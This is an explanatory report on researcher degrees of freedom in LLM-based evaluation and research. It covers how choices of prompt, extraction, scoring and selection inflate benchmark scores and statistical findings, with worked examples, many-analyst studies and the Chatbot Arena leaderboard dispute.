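# Researcher degrees of freedom in LLM-based evaluation and research

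## What an LLM pipeline is and where its choices enter

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices about design, measurement, analysis and reporting that a study's research question leaves open. The term comes from psychology. Studies that use large language models involve the same choices about samples and statistics as experiments on people, but researchers must also decide which model to use, how to word the prompt, how to interpret the answers, and how to combine many answers into one number. Two careful researchers can start from the same question, make different choices, and report different results without either making a mistake.

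A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and usually trained further to follow instructions. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, such as instructions, a question and perhaps some worked examples. The model then produces one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how the software picks among them. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and unlikely tokens get a better chance as the temperature rises. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers on different runs.

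A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A harness is the software that sends the items to a model, reads the responses and computes the score. When answers are free text that a simple program cannot compare with an answer key, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies another system's output.

Researchers use LLMs in two different roles. In an evaluation, the model is the object of study. The researcher measures how well it answers medical questions or finds software flaws, and the score is the finding. In other research, the model is an instrument. A political scientist might have it label thousands of newspaper articles as for or against a policy, then test whether the labels changed after an election. The finding is then about newspapers, and any errors in the labels carry over into it. Some work uses the model in both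 roles. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes experiments in which LLMs act as participants in economic games, cognitive tasks and moral dilemmas. Researchers first ran these as cheap substitutes for experiments on people. They now also run them to learn about the models themselves, since AI agents (LLM systems that act with some autonomy) have begun to negotiate and make transactions on people's behalf.

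### Five stages between a question and a score

In either role the result comes out of an LLM pipeline, the whole procedure that turns a question and some material into a result by way of a language model. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the pipeline of a benchmark as five nested steps:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The steps run from the innermost outward. D is the data set of test items, P is the prompt specification that turns an item into text for the model, and I is the inference procedure, in which the model m generates a response. E extracts and scores the answer in each response, and A aggregates the graded answers into one score. Changing any of these five components can change the score even if the model stays the same.

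For example, suppose the data set contains the question "Which port does HTTPS use by default?", with the options A (21), B (80), C (443) and D (8080), where C is correct. Somebody has already made choices by writing the question, checking its answer key and including it in the test.

In the prompt step, the evaluator puts the item into a template. For such items, Berriche and colleagues use a template that tells the model to reply directly with the option letter. Another evaluator might ask for step-by-step reasoning first, or put a few solved examples before the item.

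For the inference step, their standard settings are temperature 0, a default limit of 1,024 tokens, and no stop sequence (a string that ends the response as soon as the model produces it). The model might not follow the instruction to give the bare letter and instead write, "A secure web page uses port 443, so the answer is C."

The score for this response now depends on how the answer is extracted. A rule that accepts only a lone letter finds no valid answer. A rule that takes the first capital letter matching an option picks up the "A" at the start of the sentence and marks the response wrong. Berriche and colleagues' harness passes the response to an LLM judge, which would presumably find the C and mark it correct.

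The last step is aggregation, where researchers must choose what to divide by. If a model gets 60 of 100 items right and gives 20 unreadable answers, its accuracy is 60% over all items or 75% over the readable ones. Berriche and colleagues divide by all attempted items and count unreadable answers as wrong.

They divide the stages after the data set into nine settings: the prompt template, chat formatting, decoding method (including temperature), token limit, stop sequences, extraction rule, scoring rule, choice of denominator, and aggregation rule. A configuration is one full set of these choices, together with the items and the model. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, a single choice moved one model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

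The order of the stages also determines how well an evaluator can isolate the effect of a choice. An evaluator who has stored the model's responses can apply a second extraction rule to the same text, and any difference in the score is due to the rule alone. Testing a new prompt or temperature requires new responses, so a difference in the score may also reflect other changes between the two runs.

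The same scheme applies when researchers use an LLM as an instrument. The items are then newspaper articles or survey questions, and the extraction step produces a label or a simulated reply instead of a grade. A statistical analysis replaces the simple average at the end, so researchers also choose which cases to exclude and which other variables to adjust for. A specification is one complete path from question to result, consisting of a configuration and a statistical analysis.

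### How open choices produce false findings

When an experiment finds a difference between two groups, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. A false positive is a significant result where no real effect exists, and the .05 threshold limits the risk of one to 5% for a single test that the researcher fixed in advance. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. P-values and confidence intervals account for chance variation between samples, but not for the other ways the researcher could have analysed the same sample.

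*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom". It observed that researchers seldom settle every decision beforehand, and that it was common and accepted practice to try several analyses and report what "worked". In roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, it found that the cut-offs for excluding implausibly slow reaction times ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one helps their result.

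To show where this leads, they ran a real experiment that produced an impossible result. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for the age of each student's father, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). Every statement in the report was true, but it left out that 34 students had taken part, that some had heard a third song, and that the questionnaire had asked about many other things, such as political orientation and Canadian quarterbacks. The researchers had also checked for significance after every ten or so participants, without setting a stopping point in advance. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was smaller and p rose to .33.

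Simmons and colleagues then used simulation to measure the effect of four common freedoms. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses came out significant.

| What the simulated researcher was free to do | False positives at p < .05 |
|---|---|
| (a) Test two outcome measures and their average | 9.5% |
| (b) Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
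| (c) Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| (d) Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| (a) and (b) | 14.4% |
| (a), (b) and (c) | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each of the four options looks harmless alone, but together they make a false finding more likely than not. The figures apply to a researcher who uses every option and accepts any positive result, so they are not estimates of how many published findings are false. But real studies offer many more than four such options.

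P-hacking is trying analyses until one is significant and then reporting that one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, thought that this description missed too many people, because most researchers do not run test after test, and those who know they ran only one conclude that the problem does not apply to them. Gelman and Loken distinguish the cases using notation in which y is the data, T is a test, and φ is the set of choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons. A researcher who fixed the choices in advance computes T(y; φ). A p-hacker computes T(y; φ) for many values of φ and keeps the best result. A researcher between these two cases computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but chooses it based on the data.

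This third procedure also undermines the p-value, because a p-value depends on everything that could have happened if there were no effect, including data sets that never occurred. If other data would have led the same person to another reasonable test, the chance of a significant result is higher than the p-value of the one test suggests. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it concerns health care or the military. A difference only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would a difference only among women, because women might respond more to context. The researcher tests whichever of these patterns appears, without feeling that they have made a choice.

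Gelman and Loken also found two studies of the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year, that made different analysis choices. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. Each reported a significant result. Some researchers might reply that a paper should report what was found, whatever the original plan. Gelman and Loken sympathize, but they point out that researchers who take this position can no longer claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

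Much of a researcher's freedom in an LLM pipeline comes before any statistical test, in writing the prompt and the extraction rule. In a later post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman treats choices in processing data and choices in analysing them as the same problem. If a researcher reads the first fifty model outputs and notices that the extraction rule misses some answers, rewriting the rule usually improves the measurement. But it also lets the data shape the procedure, since the researcher might have left the rule alone if the outputs had been different.

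### What happens when many teams analyse the same data

One way to test whether real researchers diverge enough for this to matter is to give many teams the same data. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams to use records of 146,028 player-referee pairings to determine whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The paper presents all the results as odds ratios, though some teams reported theirs in other units. A ratio of 1 means equal odds of a red card, and 2 means doubled odds for players with dark skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, and 20 of the 29 teams found a significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other teams' ratings of their methods readily explained the spread.

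The range somewhat overstates the disagreement. The highest estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which is compatible with almost any effect. Many intervals overlapped, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Still, a reader who saw only one of the 29 analyses would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing a null result.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) found sharper conflict when they gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the 1,253 statistical models that produced results, a quarter showed a significant negative effect, 16.9% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed neither. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration.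 They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. The organisers catalogued the teams' decisions in detail, but about 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained even after accounting for those decisions and the researchers' characteristics.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, because the data offered at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, in areas as different as pensions and housing. An effect on support for pensions need not appear in support for housing. Similarly, in an LLM pipeline, two scoring rules that treat partial credit differently may measure slightly different things, in which case the remedy is to make the research question more exact.

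Both projects had also each picked a single topic, perhaps an unusually contentious one. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a broader test, in which at least five independent analysts reanalysed each of 100 published studies, chosen by stratified random sampling. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. Agreement on the size of the effect was much lower. Only 34% of the comparable estimates fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% fell within 0.20. The reanalysts had access to the original papers, which may have drawn some of them towards the published method. Analytic freedom therefore usually seems to affect findings less than the football and immigration studies suggest, at least in their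 direction, though its effect is far from negligible.

### Why LLM studies are especially exposed

All of these teams worked with existing data. A researcher with an LLM can also produce new data at will, and Vaccaro argues that this changes the risk. Vaccaro compares types of research by the resources another attempt requires and by how many defensible choices the researcher has.

Experiments on people leave many choices open, but each new attempt requires recruiting and paying participants, getting ethical approval and waiting for the data, which limits how many versions anyone tries. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer choices. Experiments with AI agents are cheap to rerun and also leave many choices open. Another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and twelve prompt wordings, three models, three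 temperatures, two ways of handling refusals and three outcome measures make 648 configurations before any choice of statistical test. Vaccaro ran 2,430 specifications of one experiment on whether an arbitrary number pulls a model's estimates towards it, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The discarded attempts also leave little trace. A paper can report results from one model without mentioning that its author tried two others, or print a prompt without the dozens of drafts before it. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to preregister their studies, which means committing to a public plan before they collect data.

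The comparison is qualitative, and it probably makes benchmarks look more constrained than they are. A benchmark's questions and stated metrics are fixed, but Berriche and colleagues found that published documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 pipeline settings they examined. Anyone who reruns those benchmarks has to fill in the missing settings, and can try several values for very little money.

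## How choosing among configurations distorts a result

Suppose a researcher has an LLM label the articles of two newspapers as hostile or friendly to a policy, tests whether the newspapers differ, and finds nothing. Rewording the prompt and testing again seems harmless, since each test has only a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no real difference. But the chances add up. If k tests are independent, the probability that none of them comes out significant is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

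1 − 0.95^k

When there is no real difference to find, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 23% for 5 independent tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. A researcher who wants a difference in one direction can use only about half of these false positives, so the chance of getting at least one usable result from 20 tests is 40%.

Results from different configurations of the same pipeline are rarely independent, because the configurations label the same articles. An unusual sample that produces a false positive under one prompt will often produce one under another. Correlation measures this overlap, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If every pair among 10 tests has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29%, compared with 40% for independent tests. At 0.9, it is about 13%. Correlation is why the first row of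 the table from Simmons and colleagues shows 9.5% rather than the 14% that three independent tests would give.

Highly correlated configurations can still be risky, because the formula assumes that each single test has a 5% error rate, and LLM labels can break that assumption. If a model mislabels one newspaper's irony as hostility, the test may find a difference that does not exist, and adding more articles will only make the false difference more statistically significant. Different prompts can introduce different biases, so a search across prompts may produce false positives much more often than the formula suggests.

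### Hacking risk and hacking feasibility

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from how a researcher configured the model, whether by accident or on purpose. They define the two cases separately, using Φ for the set of reasonable configurations, θ* for the true answer to the research question, and θ̂(φ) for the answer that configuration φ gives.

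- **Hacking risk** is the probability that θ̂(φ) differs from θ* when φ is a random draw from Φ.
- **Hacking feasibility** concerns one particular wrong answer. That answer is feasible if at least one configuration in Φ produces it.

For example, if 3 of 20 reasonable prompts hide a real difference between the newspapers, a researcher who picks one prompt without looking at the results has a 15% risk of missing the difference. Hiding it deliberately is also feasible, because that takes only one of the three prompts. With 20 independent tests and no real effect, the expected risk is 5%, but there is a 64% chance that a false positive is feasible. In their replication of 37 labelling tasks, Baumann and colleagues found an average risk of about 31% for the best models, and false positives were feasible for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

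Both quantities depend on which configurations count as reasonable. Baumann and colleagues exclude those that produce nonsense, but choosing among the rest still takes a lot of judgement, and adding configurations to Φ can only make more wrong answers feasible. The risk also depends on assuming that researchers choose a configuration at random. In practice they often accept a default setting or copy a prompt from an earlier paper, so their risk could be higher or lower. LLM hacking changes the data before the analysis begins, so a researcher can still p-hack the resulting labels, which compounds the problem.

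### How much the best score overstates

In an evaluation, the result is usually a score rather than a significance test, so the question is how much a score rises when someone tries K configurations and reports the best one. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve around their average, with standard deviation σ (a measure of how far scores typically fall from the average). The highest of K scores then exceeds the average by an expected

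E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first factor is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. If σ is 2 percentage points, the best of 10 configurations scores about 3.1 points above the average one, and the best of 27 about 4.0 points above. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, and going from 10 to 27 raises it by only 30%.

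If a developer reports the best of 10 prompts for its own model but uses a single prompt for a rival's, its model would therefore show a lead of about 3 points even if the two were equally good. If the developer runs the same search for both models, the inflation largely cancels out.

The winning configuration's score usually reflects both a real advantage over the others and luck with the particular test items. Scoring the winner on fresh items separates the two, because only the real advantage carries over. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ran automatic prompt searches for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, depending on the subject and the search method. Part of this gap is a real difference between the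 best prompt and a typical one, because the reference value weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally. When they chose the winner on one part of the items and scored it on another, the average over ten such splits was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the naive best score, which is a rough estimate of the part due to luck.

Luck matters more when the test set is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly generate candidate versions, score them and keep a winner. After 19 rounds, the gains on the items used for selection exceeded those on 300 separate items by 10.8 points with 16 selection items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

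Selection can inflate scores even if every developer submits one model and nobody tunes anything. A model tops a leaderboard partly because it is good and partly because the test items happened to suit it. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this "winner's curse" by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models again on each set, and checking how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

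Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest values came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 points after it. This kind of overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

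### Why more test items do not fix the prompt

A larger test set reduces luck with the items, but it does nothing about the effect of the prompt. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on average over all reasonable prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. An evaluator picks one prompt at random, tests the model on N items, and computes a 95% confidence interval in the usual way, from the variation between items alone. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is then

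√(0.8 × 0.2 / N)

With 1,000 items the standard error is 1.26 points, so the 95% interval extends about 2.5 points on either side of the score. But the chosen prompt also moves the score away from the average over prompts, typically by 2 points. The typical total error is therefore √(1.26² + 2²), or about 2.4 points, and the interval covers that average only about 70% of the time. Adding items narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the prompt's deviation.

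| Test items | Interval around the score | How often it covers the average over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 92% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 70% |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points | 30% |
| 100,000 | ±0.2 points | 10% |

These intervals still cover the model's performance with this exact prompt 95% of the time at every size. They fail when someone reads the score as a property of the model, which is how most people read benchmark scores.

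Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in real data. Three LLM judges, each with five prompt wordings, graded 4,676 pairs of model responses. Confidence intervals based on a single judge and prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. In a separate simulation, this rate fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. The 78% is the better guide to practice, because Messing set the effects of prompt, judge and temperature to similar sizes in the simulation to make the problem easy to see.

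### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of suspected selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models, and vote for the better response. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests that do not end in a tie.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random contests between models on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their developers. They found 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers did not have to publish the scores of all their variants, so they could test many and release the one that did best. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

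The researchers did not have the private variants' final scores, so they could not measure how much any developer had gained. They ran a simulation and a small experiment instead. One passage of the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while another reports about 50 points from 20 variants. By the best-of-K formula, these results imply standard deviations between variants of about 65 and 27 points respectively, so the simulation is weak evidence of the real size of the gain. For the experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

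The leaderboard's operators first replied that developers cannot just report their highest test score, because the leaderboard publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. The software developer Willison objected that a developer can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. The rule stops a developer from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but it does not prevent this selection.

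In a longer response, Arena, which runs the leaderboard, argued that the simulation used an arbitrary variance and that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping confidence intervals. Both objections are correct, but the second does not refute the argument. The 17-point gap is well within chance variation, which a developer exploits by submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher score. Arena also said that any developer may test variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the resulting gain is small, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

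Messing's results support that estimate. Messing applied the best-of-K formula to the same 4,676 contests, in which a typical model had 163 votes, and found that a developer with 27 variants could expect to gain 45 points from luck with the voters. At 3,464 votes per model, the typical number at launch, the projected gain falls to 10 points. A model with a 10-point lead would win about 51% of contests, but a gain of that size can still change the order of closely ranked models.

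For developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. This would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the rating pools votes from before and after release, a model with 2,000 of each keeps about half of the boost that chance gave its initial score.

Neither estimate includes the gain from choosing a variant that voters really do prefer. Arena considers this gain legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the rating is used only to measure what Arena's voters like, but less so if it is used to conclude that one company builds better models than another when the first had 27 attempts and the second had one.

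An automated leaderboard could be much easier to exploit. Messing also calculated the effect of replacing the human voters with a single LLM judge using a single prompt. A developer who could choose among judges and prompts could then expect to gain 41 points from 27 attempts, even with 3,464 votes per model, because adding votes does not cancel an error that every vote shares. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 7 points.

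### Who gains from which error

Developers usually benefit from high scores on capability tests and low scores on hazard tests, such as those that measure the share of dangerous requests a model fulfils. The best-of-K formula also applies to the lowest of K results. If a model fulfils 6% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between configurations, the lowest of 10 results will be around 4.5%. A developer who needs a result below 5% could report one without changing the model.

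Other parties have the opposite incentive. A company that sells safety filters, or a researcher hoping to publish a new flaw, gains from a high hazard score. A developer's incentive can also depend on how a test is used. A high score for finding software vulnerabilities helps sell a model to security teams, but the developer may then have to add safeguards or delay the release. When researchers use LLMs as instruments, most gain from finding a significant effect, but a company that wants to show that its product does not discriminate gains from finding none.

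Reporting the highest score is sometimes the right choice. When an evaluation tests whether a determined attacker could get dangerous help from a model, the average over prompts is misleading, because the attacker will look for the prompt that works best. The evaluator should search hard for that prompt and report its result on items not used in the search. The main risk is that the evaluator stops searching too early, and a developer who wants a low hazard score has little reason to continue.

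## Prompts, sampling settings and the choice of model

A language model computes the probability of the next token from every token before it, including punctuation that a person would ignore, such as whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Answer" in an exam question. Changing the punctuation usually shifts the probabilities too little to matter, but it can change the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied.

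### Five ways to change a prompt

The most obvious choice for a researcher is how to word the prompt. "Which port does HTTPS use by default?" and "What is the default HTTPS port?" mean the same thing, but they resemble different passages in the training text, so the model's likely continuations differ slightly.

Format covers separators, spacing, capital letters and the labels on answer options. Documents formatted differently tend to contain different kinds of text, and models learn these associations in training. In an example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), changing the option labels from letters to numbers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, completely reversed the ranking of four open-weight models.

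Many prompts also include a few solved examples. The model tends to continue any patterns in them, including accidental ones. If the correct answer to every example happens to be B, the model may become more likely to answer B to the next question.

The order of the answer options can change a score because some models pick a particular letter or position more often, whatever answer is there, so moving the correct answer to that place raises the score. Messing cites a 2024 study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which small changes to the answer order moved models by up to eight places in a ranking on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

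Framing is the role or situation that a prompt describes, such as "You are an expert network engineer". It can change both the content of a reply and its length or form, and the effect may not carry over from one model to another. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gives children's cognitive tests to models that accept images. It reports that an expert role raised one model's accuracy on a set of visual puzzles from 44.3% to 57.0%, but lowered the accuracy of a smaller model from the same family from 38.0% to 17.7%.

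Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside small open-weight models. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state and written h. For two prompts with the same meaning, they derived an approximate limit on how much the log probability of the correct answer can differ:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

The factor ‖∇ log p‖ measures how strongly the probability reacts to small changes in the hidden state, and ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. Prompts with the same meaning moved further apart as the language models processed them, whereas an image classifier tends to bring pictures of the same object closer together. In one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones.

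A high limit allows a large difference without causing one, and the approximation works only when the distance is small. Liu and Chu have better evidence from an experiment in which forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer consistently reduced the sensitivity. They also found that the template usually influenced the model's raw output scores more than the question did. Their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the explanation may not hold for frontier models.

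The most widely cited measurement of format effects is Sclar, Choi and colleagues' *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They wrote rules that generate equivalent prompt formats by changing the separators, spacing, capitals and option labels but not the wording. Across 53 tasks with ten random formats each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

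The format could also determine which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points in 14% of cases. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so giving every model the same format does not make a comparison fair.

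### Whether the models or the scoring are to blame

The 76-point gap is the largest of many comparisons and comes from a 2023 model. Hua and colleagues argue that even the ordinary gaps in these studies come largely from how researchers scored the answers. Multiple-choice evaluations often use log-likelihood scoring, which picks the listed option that the model considers most probable. This can go wrong if the model would have started its reply with something else, such as "The answer is". For free text, a simple matching rule can reject a correct answer because it is phrased differently.

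One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when graded by log-likelihood, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and an LLM judge compared them with the answer key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the LLM judge as 17 points, which is impossible with twelve templates and that standard deviation, so it is probably a misprint for 1.7.) With this change in scoring, the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

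On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, the rankings were as stable with the program as with a judge.

*Augur* (2026), which describes a system for predicting reactions to product and policy changes, contains an example of the same problem. In a test of only 11 cases, one model's accuracy was 0% with a general prompt and 73% with the prompt that the system uses in practice. *Augur* (2026) attributes the 0% score to answers outside the five permitted options.

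Hua and colleagues' data also show why a stable average can be misleading. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all twelve templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. They may not cancel out when a researcher compares the labels for two newspapers.

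Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a set of models including newer commercial ones in *Brittlebench* and reached the opposite conclusion. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many points each model lost under the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and word changes | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context, such as a role | Paraphrases |
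|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single alteration to the prompt changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two nearly equal models. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt changed the rankings most. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.63 to 0.67 for these alterations, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or spaces around punctuation.

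The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues used an LLM to paraphrase their templates, and paraphrasing had the smallest effect of any alteration on nearly every model in Romanou and colleagues' tests. Typos lowered scores most consistently. They matter for predicting how a model will perform with real users, but a careful evaluator doesn't choose between a prompt with typos and one without. The other three columns are therefore more relevant to researchers' freedom, and they show losses of 2 points or less for Claude Opus 4.5.

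The table also overstates the typical effect, because each entry is the worst result from several alterations. Each result comes from a single run, so the worst one is partly due to bad luck.

Hua and colleagues' remedy still leaves the evaluator with choices, because an LLM judge needs its own prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small LLM judges chose between pairs of responses to ten questions, and rewording the judging prompt changed the preferred response for two or three of the questions.

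Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, seem to be less sensitive to the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts. One simply asked the question, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the last asked for only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores that high have little room to vary, but those of the two weakest models, at around 60%, also varied by no more than 1.5 points. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference either.

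Ku's results also show how easily chance can look like a prompt effect. On a smaller test of 77 questions, one of the weak models scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a significant difference (p = .010). On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. A researcher who ran only the small test could have published a 17-point effect of prompt wording.

Reasoning protects less well against typos, missing words and extra spaces in the question. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the average loss from these errors fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

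Studies also measure the prompt's importance differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open-weight models' results to changes in the prompt, whereas Messing attributes 0.5% of the variance on MMLU to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound because it includes every change in an individual answer, even changes that cancel out and random variation between runs. Messing's figure appears to include only shifts common to all the answers.

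Even 0.5% of the variance can matter. If a model is right 80% of the time, the variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and 0.5% of that is 0.0008. The square root is 0.028, so an effect of this size would typically move the benchmark score by 2.8 points if all items share it.

The opinion paper *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) coined the term PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes") for rewriting a prompt until the results fit a hypothesis. It advises researchers to avoid LLMs for most data analysis. The measurements do not justify such a broad rule, because with sound scoring and a recent model, rewording a prompt often moves the average score by only a point or two. That is enough to reorder closely matched models or change the result of a borderline test, but probably not to create a large difference where none exists.

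### Temperature and repeated runs

Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate i a raw score zᵢ. The software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. A reply contains hundreds or thousands of such draws, and one early difference can change the rest of the text.

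Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, measured how much a score varies between identical runs by testing one model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by 3 points or more. An engineer who changed the prompt between two such runs could easily have attributed the difference to the new prompt. Reporting only the best run would have raised the score about 2 points above the average of 83.9%. A paired test, which compared the runs problem by problem, gave no false alarms.

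Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the output can still vary because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

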